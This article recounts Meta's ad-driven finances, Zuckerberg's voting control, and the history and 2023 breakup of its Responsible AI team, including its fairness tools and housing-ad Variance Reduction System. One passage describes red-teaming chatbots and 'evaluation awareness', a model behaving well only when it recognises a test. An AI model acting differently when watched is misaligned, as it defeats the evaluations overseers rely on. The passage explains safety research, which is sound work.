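# Meta's Breakup of Its Responsible AI Team and the Reorganisation of Its FAIR Research Lab

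## Meta's business and its AI research units

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and one of the few firms that train very large AI models. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team (RAI), the central team that worked on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in its AI systems. In 2025 it placed its research laboratory, FAIR, inside a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and cut about 600 jobs across that division. In June 2026 it hired a safety team, which it let go by October. These events raise the question of whether a parent company that depends on advertising will keep paying for research that finds, measures or reduces harm from AI systems.

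### How Meta earns its money

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, of which advertising brought in $196.18 billion, or 97.6%. The rest came from other income on the apps ($2.58 billion) and from Reality Labs, the segment that makes headsets and smart glasses ($2.21 billion). Operating income was $83.28 billion, or 41% of revenue, and net income was $60.46 billion after an unusually large tax charge. In its *Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before each annual vote, Meta writes that "our business model is ads so our services can be free."

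Nearly all of Meta's income comes from advertising, and its advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows multiplied by their average price. Meta reported that in 2025 it showed 12% more ads than the year before and charged 9% more per ad on average. Together, these increases account for the 22% growth in its advertising revenue (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22).

Engagement, the industry's word for the time people spend on an app and what they do there, affects both the number of ads Meta shows and their price. The number depends on how many people open the apps, how long they stay, and how densely Meta places ads among the posts. A person who closes Instagram after ten minutes instead of twenty sees roughly half as many. The price depends on how well the ads work. Advertisers make no long-term commitments to Meta and can cut their budgets when ads stop selling things, so Meta needs to predict who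 will respond to which ad. It bases those predictions partly on what people watch, like, follow and click, so lower engagement also leaves it with less data for targeting ads.

In the last quarter of 2025, Meta showed 18% more ads than a year earlier, while the number of people using its apps on an average day rose 7%, to 3.58 billion. Each user therefore saw about a tenth more ads on average. Longer sessions, denser ad placement, or both could explain the increase, but the published figures do not separate them.

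AI research is directly relevant to this business because machine-learning systems choose the posts and ads that each person sees. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, described work on merging language models with its recommendation and advertising systems. To the extent that this work succeeds, the same research will improve both the chatbot and the ad business, and Meta's AI research will become harder to separate from its advertising.

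Safety research could conflict with such a business. Proxy Impact, a firm that works with investors on shareholder proposals, made this point in a May 2026 letter supporting a proposal to study tying executives' pay to child safety. Its *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) warned that redesigning the platform could reduce engagement, limit the collection of behavioural data and make ad targeting less efficient. Proxy Impact was campaigning for the proposal and did not measure these effects, but its argument follows from the arithmetic above.

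The incentive does not run only one way, however. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to settle litigation over teenagers' mental health and social media, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion. For the third quarter Meta (2026) recorded a charge of $9.89 billion for it, which took away some 43% of the operating income that the company would otherwise have reported. Research that caught such harms early might have been cheap by comparison. (It might also have handed the plaintiffs more documents, which is one reason a company may prefer not to commission it.)

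Advertising also pays for work that loses money. In 2025 Meta's apps earned an operating profit of $102.47 billion, while Reality Labs lost $19.19 billion. Meta spent $57.37 billion on research and development that year, 31% more than in 2024, but it reports that sum as a single line, with no separate figure for FAIR or safety work. Outsiders have to rely on less precise evidence than a budget, such as the creation and closure of teams, departures and publications, to judge whether Meta's support for safety research has grown or shrunk.

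### Who can overrule Zuckerberg

Meta has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, as ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, explained when it published a shareholder proposal. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares. According to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026), he held about 341.2 million of them on 1 October 2026, along with 1.2 million Class A shares. These holdings give him 13.4% of the company and 60.6% of the votes.

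No shareholder resolution can pass against his wishes, even if every other investor supports it. Investors have tried to change this. In *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page hosted by the responsible investment network PRI, the sponsors of a proposal for one vote per share claim that 84% of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2024. A proposal on the share structure came up again at the 2026 annual meeting, and the board recommended voting against it, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. The board also opposed a proposal for a report on oversight of AI data use, saying that its existing reviews made the report unnecessary.

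Meta classifies eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 as independent. The twelfth is Zuckerberg, who is both chairman and chief executive. The board can legally reject his plans or dismiss him as chief executive, but directors serve one-year terms, and he holds most of the votes at the next election.

In October 2026, for example, Meta wanted to raise money for AI by selling new shares, and it created a third class, Class C, with no votes. CNA reports that a special committee of independent directors, which considered the plan, proposed "sunset" provisions under which Zuckerberg's Class B shares would turn into ordinary Class A shares if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold much of his stake. He indicated that he would not support them, or any other step that led to his losing voting control. The committee still recommended the new class unanimously. On 20 October,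 holding companies with 56.1% of the votes gave written consent, according to Meta's *Information Statement* (2026). (This is lower than Zuckerberg's total share of the votes because the companies hold most of his shares but not all.) The plan required no other shareholder approval, and Meta held no meeting. The change takes effect on 19 January 2027.

Zuckerberg was in no immediate danger of losing his voting majority. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost it. There were other motives, including a proposed Californian wealth tax, since Class C shares would let him sell stock without giving up votes. Still, the committee named preserving his leadership as a key objective, which he secured on his own terms.

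Shareholder pressure is a weak explanation for cuts to safety research at Meta, though it might explain them at a company with dispersed ownership. Zuckerberg has kept Reality Labs going through losses that few other chief executives could have defended, and he could have protected a safety team costing a tiny fraction as much. The market still constrains him to some extent. Meta's share-based pay came to $20.43 billion in 2025, so a falling share price makes it harder to keep engineers. Courts and regulators can also constrain him, as the settlement over teenagers shows. Within the company, though, what happens to a research unit largely reflects what he and the managers he chose wanted.

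### Four kinds of safety-relevant research

People use "AI safety" for kinds of work that otherwise have little in common. Four of them appear in Meta's history, and they differ in method, in the harm they address and in how directly they relate to advertising.

Research on the fairness and integrity of ranking and ads examines the systems that determine which posts and ads people see. Suppose an employer asks Meta to show a job ad to an audience that is half women. If the delivery system learns that men click on such ads more often, it may show the ad to an audience that is 70% men. Researchers measure the gap between the people who saw the ad and those who could have seen it, and test changes to the system to narrow it. Integrity research works similarly but examines whether ranking spreads false, hateful or abusive posts. Both kinds of research deal with the systems that earn Meta's revenue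 and may require the company to give up some predicted clicks.

Some research examines how the products affect the people who use them. In one design, researchers ask a randomly chosen group of users to stay off an app for a month, then compare their sleep, mood or loneliness with that of a group who were not asked to stop. Random assignment matters because unhappy people may spend more time online for reasons unrelated to the app. This research conflicts most clearly with Meta's advertising business, because if it shows that some people are better off using an app less, the remedy would leave Meta with less user attention to sell to advertisers.

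Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, write text or make images. Work on safeguards for them includes red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. A tester might pose as a distressed teenager and see whether the chatbot can be talked into giving advice on self-harm. Engineers then retrain the model on better answers, or add a filter that checks each request and reply. This research fits naturally in a product team, because replies that embarrass the company make the chatbot a worse product. It has less to do with ad sales, at least until the chatbot carries ads or supplies data for them.

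Frontier risk and alignment research deals with severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the system. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A typical test measures how much a model helps with tasks that a would-be attacker would find difficult. Another checks for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested, because good behaviour during a recognised test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Almost none of this research bears on engagement, but a worrying result can delay a launch, and the work also competes for researchers and computing power.

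An advertising business thus has a strong motive to neglect the first two kinds of work, on ranking and on users, and a less obvious motive to neglect safeguards or frontier risk. If advertising fully explained what Meta did, one would expect research on ranking, ads and users to suffer most. Cuts mainly to frontier risk or basic research would suggest another cause, such as the race to release models.

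### The units

Meta divided this work among several units and has often changed the division. RAI worked mainly on the fairness of ranking, ads and other AI systems. FAIR was a basic research lab, and only part of its research was relevant to safety. The GenAI group, the product organisation for generative AI, needed safeguards for the models it shipped. Teams attached to the apps, outside all of these units, did much of the research on effects on users. Frontier risk became prominent at Meta only from 2025, so it belongs mostly to the MSL period.

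| Unit | Founded | Head | Place in the company | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAIR | December 2013, as Facebook AI Research; later renamed Fundamental AI Research | Yann LeCun at first; Joelle Pineau until May 2025, then Rob Fergus | Research laboratory | Became part of MSL on 30 June 2025; lost jobs that October |
| RAI | 2019, by the usual dating | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in its early years | Central team; part of the Social Impact group from 2022 | Split up in November 2023, with most staff going to the GenAI group |
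| GenAI group | February 2023 | Ahmad Al-Dahle | Product organisation | Divided in May 2025; its teams then went into MSL |
| MSL | 30 June 2025 | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Division for Meta's AI work, FAIR included | Cut about 600 jobs in October 2025 |
| TBD Lab | Summer 2025 | Alexandr Wang | Small group inside MSL that trains Meta's largest models | Exempt from the October 2025 cuts |

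Closing one unit therefore does not end all safety-relevant research at Meta. When RAI ended, its fairness specialists could move to work on chatbot safeguards, which kept them at Meta but did not necessarily continue their work on fairness. A job cut at FAIR might remove someone who studied privacy or someone who studied machine translation, and the reported number of cuts would be the same. A unit's name is a poor guide to what research stopped when it closed, so one has to look at what its members were doing.

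## What the Responsible AI team worked on, 2018–2022

In April 2018, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela started a five-person group at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) that grew into RAI. Karen Hao's *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, is the fullest account of its early years. Quiñonero had joined Facebook from Microsoft in 2012 and worked first on ads. Within about a year his team had built models that predicted who would click on which ad, and the news feed's engineers adopted the same technique to predict which posts people would like or share. In 2014 he took charge of Applied Machine Learning, the group that put new AI research into Facebook's products. He therefore knew the ranking systems well and had helped create the problems his new group would study.

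In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In response to the scandal, Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked Quiñonero for a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Its members called it the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL. In 2020 it merged with a data privacy team and became Responsible AI.

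The usual founding date of 2019 matches neither event. It may reflect the team's growth, since its engineering director, Rachad Alao, joined in April 2019, after Zuckerberg had taken an interest in the work. The work began in 2018, and the unit that Meta split up in 2023 had existed under that name for about three years.

SAIL's members initially hoped to write guidelines for the product teams and eventually to become a central office that could stop AI projects that broke them. One early proposal was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them until a reader chose to see them. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of the ideas were never carried out.

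### The turn towards bias

In late August 2018, President Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook of suppressing conservative posts. On 20 September, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL began. He wanted to know what Quiñonero had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderate posts. From then on, reducing bias was the team's first priority, and the team had more money and staff to work on it.

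Hao's investigation is mainly about this change. Facebook's communications staff had approached her in spring 2020 and offered her a closer look at the company's AI work. She interviewed Quiñonero repeatedly by video, with a press officer on the call, and also spoke to executives, current and former employees, people elsewhere in the industry and outside experts. Many asked for anonymity because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retaliation.

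Hao concluded that Facebook had steered the team towards work on bias, meaning algorithms that discriminate against particular groups of users, and away from misinformation and polarisation. Some of Facebook's own studies had found that models that maximise engagement tend to favour inflammatory posts, so limiting such posts would reduce engagement. Work on bias did not have that effect, and Hao argued that it also helped Facebook head off regulation.

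Facebook replied through spokespeople whom Hao quotes. One denied that the company had pursued this work to protect growth or in anticipation of new laws: "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do." On misinformation, a spokesperson said that no single team did the work because Facebook spread it among teams with the relevant expertise. Schroepfer had earlier told Hao something different. An important and poorly defined problem needs a dedicated team, he said, and the company still needs that central team once product teams take on more of the work. (Meta faced the same choice between central and embedded staff when it broke up RAI in 2023.)

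Hao's claim about the team's scope is solid. Quiñonero told her that his team could not study everything and that misinformation in ranking was a job for others. Hao then reviewed a list of Facebook's other initiatives on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation, and found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to address these problems. Facebook did have another remedy, which Zuckerberg proposed in a public note in November 2018. He acknowledged that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to breaking the company's rules, and proposed training models to detect such posts and push them down the feed. Hao thought this a weak remedy, because a detector needs thousands of examples of each new kind of falsehood, and whatever it misses still benefits from a ranking system that rewards engagement.

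Representative Debbie Dingell cited the article two weeks after it appeared, while questioning Zuckerberg in Congress. MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem* (2021) reports that Dingell asked him whether his statement about rule-breaking and engagement was still accurate.

The claim about motive is harder to establish. Hao attributes everything to Zuckerberg's desire for growth, in which she includes his fear of Republican legislators. Growth defined that broadly could explain almost anything a company does to stay out of trouble. Her evidence better fits a narrower reading, in which political pressure led the team to focus on bias, and the alternatives were unattractive because they would have reduced engagement. The advertising motive alone cannot explain why research on bias grew under pressure from the top while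 nobody had the job of changing what the ranking models maximised.

### What the team's tools compared

The team's best-known tool, Fairness Flow, began as a measure of bias that Isabel Kloumann, a founding member of SAIL, brought from Facebook's data science group. Engineers use it to compare a model's accuracy for different groups, such as speakers with different accents. It offers four definitions of fairness, because the definitions can conflict. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) explains how the team approached such conflicts. The paper does not use the name Fairness Flow, but Kloumann and Quiñonero are among its sixteen authors.

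Their main example is a doctor deciding which patients to treat for a suspected cancer. The doctor can sort patients by risk but cannot tell which patients in a risk category have cancer. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of cancer exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. In general, if a missed case is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + *c*).

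| Chance of cancer | Women (of whom ill) | Men (of whom ill) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Do not treat |
| About 16% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Do not treat |
| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |

The doctor applies the same rule to everyone, but the error rates differ between women and men. The rule misses two of the nine cancers among women (22%) and three of the seven among men (43%). It also leads to needless treatment for 11 of the 25 healthy women and 6 of the 25 healthy men. These gaps arise because more of the men fall into the low-risk categories.

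Also treating the twelve men with a 16% risk, to narrow the first gap, would leave men as a group worse off. It would catch two more cancers, which count for eight units of harm, but lead to ten needless treatments. Bakalar and colleagues therefore argue that where a given error does the same harm in both groups, a fair system applies the same threshold to both, even if their error rates differ. If a cancer were deadlier in women, they would want a lower threshold for women.

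To test an existing system, such as a filter that removes posts for bullying when their score passes a cutoff, the team examined posts with scores near the cutoff and fitted a weighted regression line to estimate the share that were bullying at the cutoff itself. If that share were 80% for one group's posts and 60% for another's, the filter would be removing the second group's posts on weaker evidence. The team could also use the share to calculate how much weight the filter gave a missed bullying post relative to a wrongful removal. This weight is *c* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share at the cutoff. In this example, it is a quarter for the first group and two-thirds for the second.

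The people who label posts may be biased too, and a model trained on their labels will reproduce the bias. Labellers answer only yes or no, so the team had no scores near a cutoff to examine. Instead, it compared their answers with an expert's to find their rates of false positives and false negatives. It then used signal detection theory, a model of decision-making from psychology, to infer from those rates how much evidence labellers needed before answering yes.

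Bakalar and colleagues also objected to equal error rates on practical grounds, because obvious cases distort them. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low rate of wrongful removals, whatever happens to its borderline posts. Harassers could exploit such a rule by flooding the site with crude abuse that the filter catches easily. Their group's rate of missed cases would fall, and the filter would have to become more lenient towards their other posts to restore equality.

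Members of the team under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global policy, reviewed models that detect misinformation. A former researcher told Hao that they believed a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals, and that they blocked one for this reason even though it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Under RAI's own guidance, a fair model would flag more posts from one side if that side posted more misinformation. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such interventions and declined to discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. Many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow.

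Even when engineers apply it well, this method can only show whether a system treats groups consistently. Bakalar and colleagues leave decisions about a product's purpose and the relative harm of its errors to the people who set policy. A recommender that steered every group towards extremist pages at the same rate could pass the test. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit that studies technology companies, raised this problem with Hao: "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?"

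Facebook also left the test largely optional. Hao found that none of the teams working directly on the news feed, ads or other products had to run it, and that pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth.

### The Variance Reduction System

Meta faced legal pressure over fairness in housing ads. Advertisers can discriminate by choosing who may see an ad, and in 2019 Facebook settled with civil rights groups by restricting those choices for housing, job and credit ads. The restrictions did not address the skew that Meta's own delivery system can add when it selects which eligible users see an ad. The Justice Department sued over that skew in June 2022, calling the suit its first case challenging algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

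The court approved a settlement within a week. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act. That equals about 18 seconds of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement also required Meta to change how it delivers housing ads, a more demanding obligation that led to the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

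Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, described how it works. VRS compares two sets of proportions. The eligible ratio is a group's share of the audience that the advertiser selected, with each person weighted by the number of ads they see, since someone who rarely opens the apps has few chances to see this one. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta actually showed the ad. The paper calls the gap between them "variance", although it is not the variance of statistics:

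gap = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|

Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, but the audience that sees it is 8% Black, 16% Hispanic, 66% white and 10% other. The differences are 7, 4, 11 and 0 percentage points. They add up to 22, and the gap is half of that, or 11%. To close it, Meta would have to move 11% of the showings from white users to Black and Hispanic users.

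Meta does not have reliable records of its users' race, so it estimates the racial mix of an ad's audience with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method from the RAND Corporation. The method uses census statistics to estimate the probability that a person with a given surname and zip code belongs to each racial group. VRS collects the surnames and zip codes of people who saw an ad into a batch, estimates the batch's racial mix, adds the result to a running total and clears the batch. It also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, which makes it hard to work out from the totals whether any particular person was among them.

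VRS makes its correction in the auction that Meta holds whenever a space for an ad opens in someone's feed. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid plus a term for quality, and the highest score wins. VRS can multiply a housing ad's bid to raise its chances, and a controller determines when. Meta trained the controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards for the right result. For instance, if women have seen too little of an ad, showing it to a woman earns a reward. The controller's inputs are the direction of the current gaps and a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour. Sex and race have separate controllers, and if their outputs conflict, VRS leaves the bid unchanged.

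The controller never receives the user's own sex or race, but it does receive a summary of the user's behaviour. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), its technical account for a wider audience, acknowledges that these summaries probably correlate with demographic traits. The controller could hardly pick the right users if they didn't. The privacy protection keeps explicit labels out of the auction, but the system still depends on inference from what people do.

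Ads with few showings are harder to correct. Meta explains that if the system measures the gap after every 15 showings, it has 1,000 rounds to adjust an ad with 15,000 showings, but only ten for an ad with 150. Measuring more often would help, but smaller batches would weaken the privacy protection.

In a two-week trial on Meta's live ads system, Timmaraju and colleagues measured the share of ads whose gap exceeded 10%, excluding ads shown fewer than 300 times. That share fell by 54% for gender and 30% for estimated race when VRS could only raise bids, and by 76% and 54% when it could also lower them. The results fell short of the simulations, in which the second version had achieved reductions of 92% and 68%.

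The settlement required Meta to meet targets on this measure, which the Justice Department announced in January 2023. They applied to the vast majority of housing ads on Meta's platforms. By the end of that year, the gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of those ads by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race or ethnicity, so almost a fifth could exceed the limit on race or ethnicity without a breach. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, would check the figures, and the court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026.

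The targets also apply only within the audience the advertiser chose. If a landlord advertises in a largely white area, the ad can meet the targets while reaching few Black users. Meta limits this somewhat by requiring housing ads that target a location to cover a radius of at least 15 miles.

### Who built it, and how the two efforts fared

VRS was a joint project. Meta credits several dozen staff, including engineers, lawyers, policy specialists and its Civil Rights Team, and Timmaraju and colleagues thank the Ads Fairness, Responsible AI and Integrity teams. RAI's part is clearest in policy and in the measurement of race. Miranda Bogen, a co-author of both technical accounts, signed Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) as a policy manager in Responsible AI. She had earlier helped to write an outside study of biased ad delivery on Facebook. She and Alao,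 RAI's engineering director, also helped to write a 2021 paper on assessing fairness by race at Meta, which Timmaraju and colleagues cite for the company's version of the surname method. RAI's research on measurement evidently supplied one part of the system, which the settlement made indispensable.

Use of Fairness Flow remained optional. By January 2023 Meta was using it to look for faults in its advertising models, and said it was "exploring ways to address issues should we find them". Nobody outside the company had set a target for that work or could enforce one.

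VRS had both, and it outlasted the team. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), a running account by Meta's vice president of civil rights, records that the reviewer verified compliance in July 2023 and again that December, less than a month after Meta had split up RAI. Guidehouse issued three more reports in 2024. In October 2023, Meta also extended the system to US job and credit ads, which the housing settlement did not cover. US law forbids discrimination in those areas too, so Meta may have acted partly out of fear of another lawsuit. Still, extending the system it had built for housing was presumably much cheaper than building a new one.

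*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports outside researchers' tests of 36 pairs of ads, in which one ad of each pair ran with VRS and the other without. VRS generally narrowed the gap. Without it, the gap by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. But VRS also raised the cost of each showing, so a given budget reached fewer people. Meta had written in 2023 that the multipliers it adjusts do not necessarily change what advertisers pay. *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025), an explainer on the same evaluation by the civil rights group Upturn, describes the shortcomings as structural.

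When showings cost more, a landlord who spends the same budget gets fewer of them. Much of the burden falls on the landlord and on the people who no longer see the ad, while Meta still collects the money. VRS therefore shows that Meta will maintain fairness work under a court's supervision, but it is weak evidence that Meta would accept a large loss of revenue for it. The supervision also had an end date from the start, so what Meta does with the system after June 2026 is a better guide to its own priorities than its earlier compliance.

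## The breakup of the Responsible AI team in 2023

Fourteen months before it broke up RAI, Meta closed another team that looked for harm in its products. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product groups find potential harms to society in anything they were building, whether or not it used AI. The team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). They consulted outside academics, privacy specialists and users. They advised Facebook Dating against including a race filter, according to the Wall Street Journal's report on the closure, as cited by PC Gamer.

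Meta disbanded the team in September 2022. It told the Journal that it remained committed to the team's goals and would move most members to other roles, but it did not guarantee everyone a job. Engadget's summary of the Journal's report, *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*, says that Meta gave no reason for the decision, while GamesIndustry.biz's summary, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, says that Meta thought teams for specific issues would work better than a single general one.

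Meta was also short of money by its own standards. In July 2022 it reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and by September its shares had lost more than half their value since the start of the year. But closing a small team saves little if most of its members stay. In March 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported Meta's statement that most of them were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams. Meta no longer had a team that could examine any product from outside the group that made it.

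### RAI before the breakup

Esteban Arcaute, RAI's director, assured Bove in the same month that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta". By then RAI had moved out of Meta's central AI organisation and into the Social Impact group. Meta also laid off some of the team's members during 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

The only figures for the team's size come from an October 2023 report by the news site Insider. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of that report written partly with AI tools, lists 30 people in 2020, nearly 40 at the peak and an estimated 25 by that October. If these numbers are right, RAI had lost about a third of its staff before Meta broke it up. Meta was cutting jobs across the company at the time, so the decline does not show that Meta singled out RAI.

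The team's work had also shifted towards compliance. One insider described its new purpose as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again." Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI organisation until June 2022, told Insider that the shift began in 2022 under Arcaute. He found it reasonable but said that not everyone welcomed it. The timing fits the housing settlement of June 2022, which gave Meta a legal duty that RAI's specialists could help it meet. The team also published more than 20 "system cards", which explain to the public how Meta's AI systems recommend content on Facebook and Instagram, though some insiders complained about how long the cards took.

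ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* gives a harsher description, based on Insider's reporting. It says RAI had "little autonomy", had to work through layers of bureaucracy, and was a "shell of a team" after the restructuring. This description comes from unnamed people in a single report, but it fits Hao's earlier finding that Meta's main product teams could ignore RAI's best-known tool.

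Other companies made similar cuts in the same months. Bove reports that Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, that Twitter cut its ethical AI team within a week of Elon Musk's takeover, and that Amazon laid off the equivalent team at Twitch, its streaming service. In a leaked recording, Microsoft executives told the ethics team that the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's technology in its products as fast as possible. Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services, so its cuts suggest that competition in generative AI can put pressure on a central ethics team even at a company that doesn't rely mainly on advertising.

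### The November decision

The Information, a technology news site, first reported RAI's breakup, based on an internal post. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* reports that most of the staff would join the GenAI group and the rest would move to AI infrastructure. Verdict describes AI infrastructure as the division that works on the systems and tools Meta needs to develop and run its AI products.

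Meta confirmed the change on Saturday 18 November 2023. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies (Reuters report published in The Financial Express as *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team*, 2023). Jon Carvill, Meta's senior director of communications for AI, said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs" and that the people moving to the GenAI group would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

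Meta never published how many people moved, how many left, or the budget for their work before and after the move. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the reorganisation only changed reporting lines or ended a research programme. Meta's statement is compatible with all 25 people continuing their projects on new teams, in which case Meta lost little. It is also compatible with half of them leaving and the rest taking up whatever their new managers needed, in which case most of the work stopped.

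Four weeks earlier, in a submission to the UK AI Safety Summit dated 20 October, Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", and gave privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency as examples of the team's subjects. The sentence may have been literally true, since Meta was still paying the staff, but a government official would have taken it to mean that the team had a future. It is unclear when Meta decided on the breakup, so whoever wrote the submission may not have known of the plan, or there may have been no plan yet. After the breakup, Meta again said that it would continue to invest, but in "safe and responsible AI" development, and did not mention a team.

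The submission also shows that Meta already had people working on safeguards for generative models, so moving RAI's staff to the GenAI group added people to existing work. It describes the testing of Llama 2, a Meta language model that outside developers can download and adapt. Employees, contractors and outside firms had red-teamed the model to see whether it would help with crimes or produce hateful content or unqualified medical or legal advice, among other faults. They also tested whether it could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and Meta called the findings "marginal".

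Outside analysts, none of whom claimed inside knowledge, offered TechTarget several explanations for the decision. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that RAI may have contributed too little to revenue, or that Meta expected new AI laws to make compliance more urgent than advice from an internal ethics team. Nikhil Lai of Forrester, a research firm, pointed to Meta's cost-cutting in 2023, which the company called its "year of efficiency".

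### Central team or embedded staff

Meta said it broke up the team because specialists do more good inside the teams that build products. It had made the same argument in June 2022, when it broke up its central AI organisation. Meta (2022) wrote that centralised approaches have limits because product teams sometimes cannot manage the final step of putting a central group's work to use. Computing, a British trade publication, called the breakup of RAI sensible and compared it with "shifting left" in software security, which means looking for weaknesses early in a project instead of adding protection at the end.

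The benefit is easy to see when a team trains a model. For example, a speech recognition system might make twice as many errors with one accent because few speakers in its training data have it. A specialist who is present when the team collects the data can ask for more recordings. A specialist who first sees the system a week before launch can only propose delaying it, launching it with the fault, or withholding it from some users.

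The obvious objection to embedding specialists in product teams is that they report to the managers whose launches they question. A specialist who wants to delay a product may have to persuade the manager who sets her priorities and assesses her performance, and whose own success depends on launching it. A central team has its own head, who can take a dispute to someone more senior.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on both arguments. The researchers interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each, mainly current or former ethics staff at technology companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. They included four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars.

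The interviewees agreed with Meta that they should be involved early. Product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before its release, when changes were expensive, and the work went better when they joined at the design stage. But their accounts suggest that early access is not enough. Product managers controlled the time and money needed for a fairness test or a new dataset, while company leaders set the launch dates. One former employee said some teams welcomed her suggestions but told her they had no time before launch. Another said that sometimes no vice president would defend his team if it got in the way of a release.

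Performance targets added to the difficulty. One interviewee, whom the researchers call James, had been an intern at a large company whose business model centred on engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its system alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while there, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement. One would expect the same conflict in a company like Meta, and moving James to a different team would not have resolved it. The people who wanted to change the product had to prove a future financial loss, while the gains from engagement already appeared in the company's metrics.

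Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews, and that ethical problems rarely came up. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His case illustrates a weakness of leaving the work to product teams, because a team that sees no ethical problems will not ask anyone to check for them.

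Reorganisation itself did damage, because ethics staff usually had no power to order changes and relied on personal relationships with engineers and managers, which a new structure could break. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out what others had already tried. RAI went through a transfer, layoffs and a breakup in about seventeen months. Even if embedding is better in the long run, RAI's members had to rebuild these relationships.

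The study cannot show which structure works better, mainly because the researchers did not compare companies that had central teams with those that had embedded staff. Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google Research, contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so those who talked may not be typical. The researchers withheld the companies' names, and it is unclear whether Meta was among them. Their interviews suggest that both arrangements fail if nobody with an interest in safety can delay a launch.

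Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that companies should combine the two approaches, with ethics specialists working alongside engineers during development and a separate group overseeing risk, legal and compliance issues. Meta remained close to this model because it kept its lawyers and its civil rights staff, who continued to report on the housing ads system. But it no longer had a central group that could do technical research on fairness for any part of the company.

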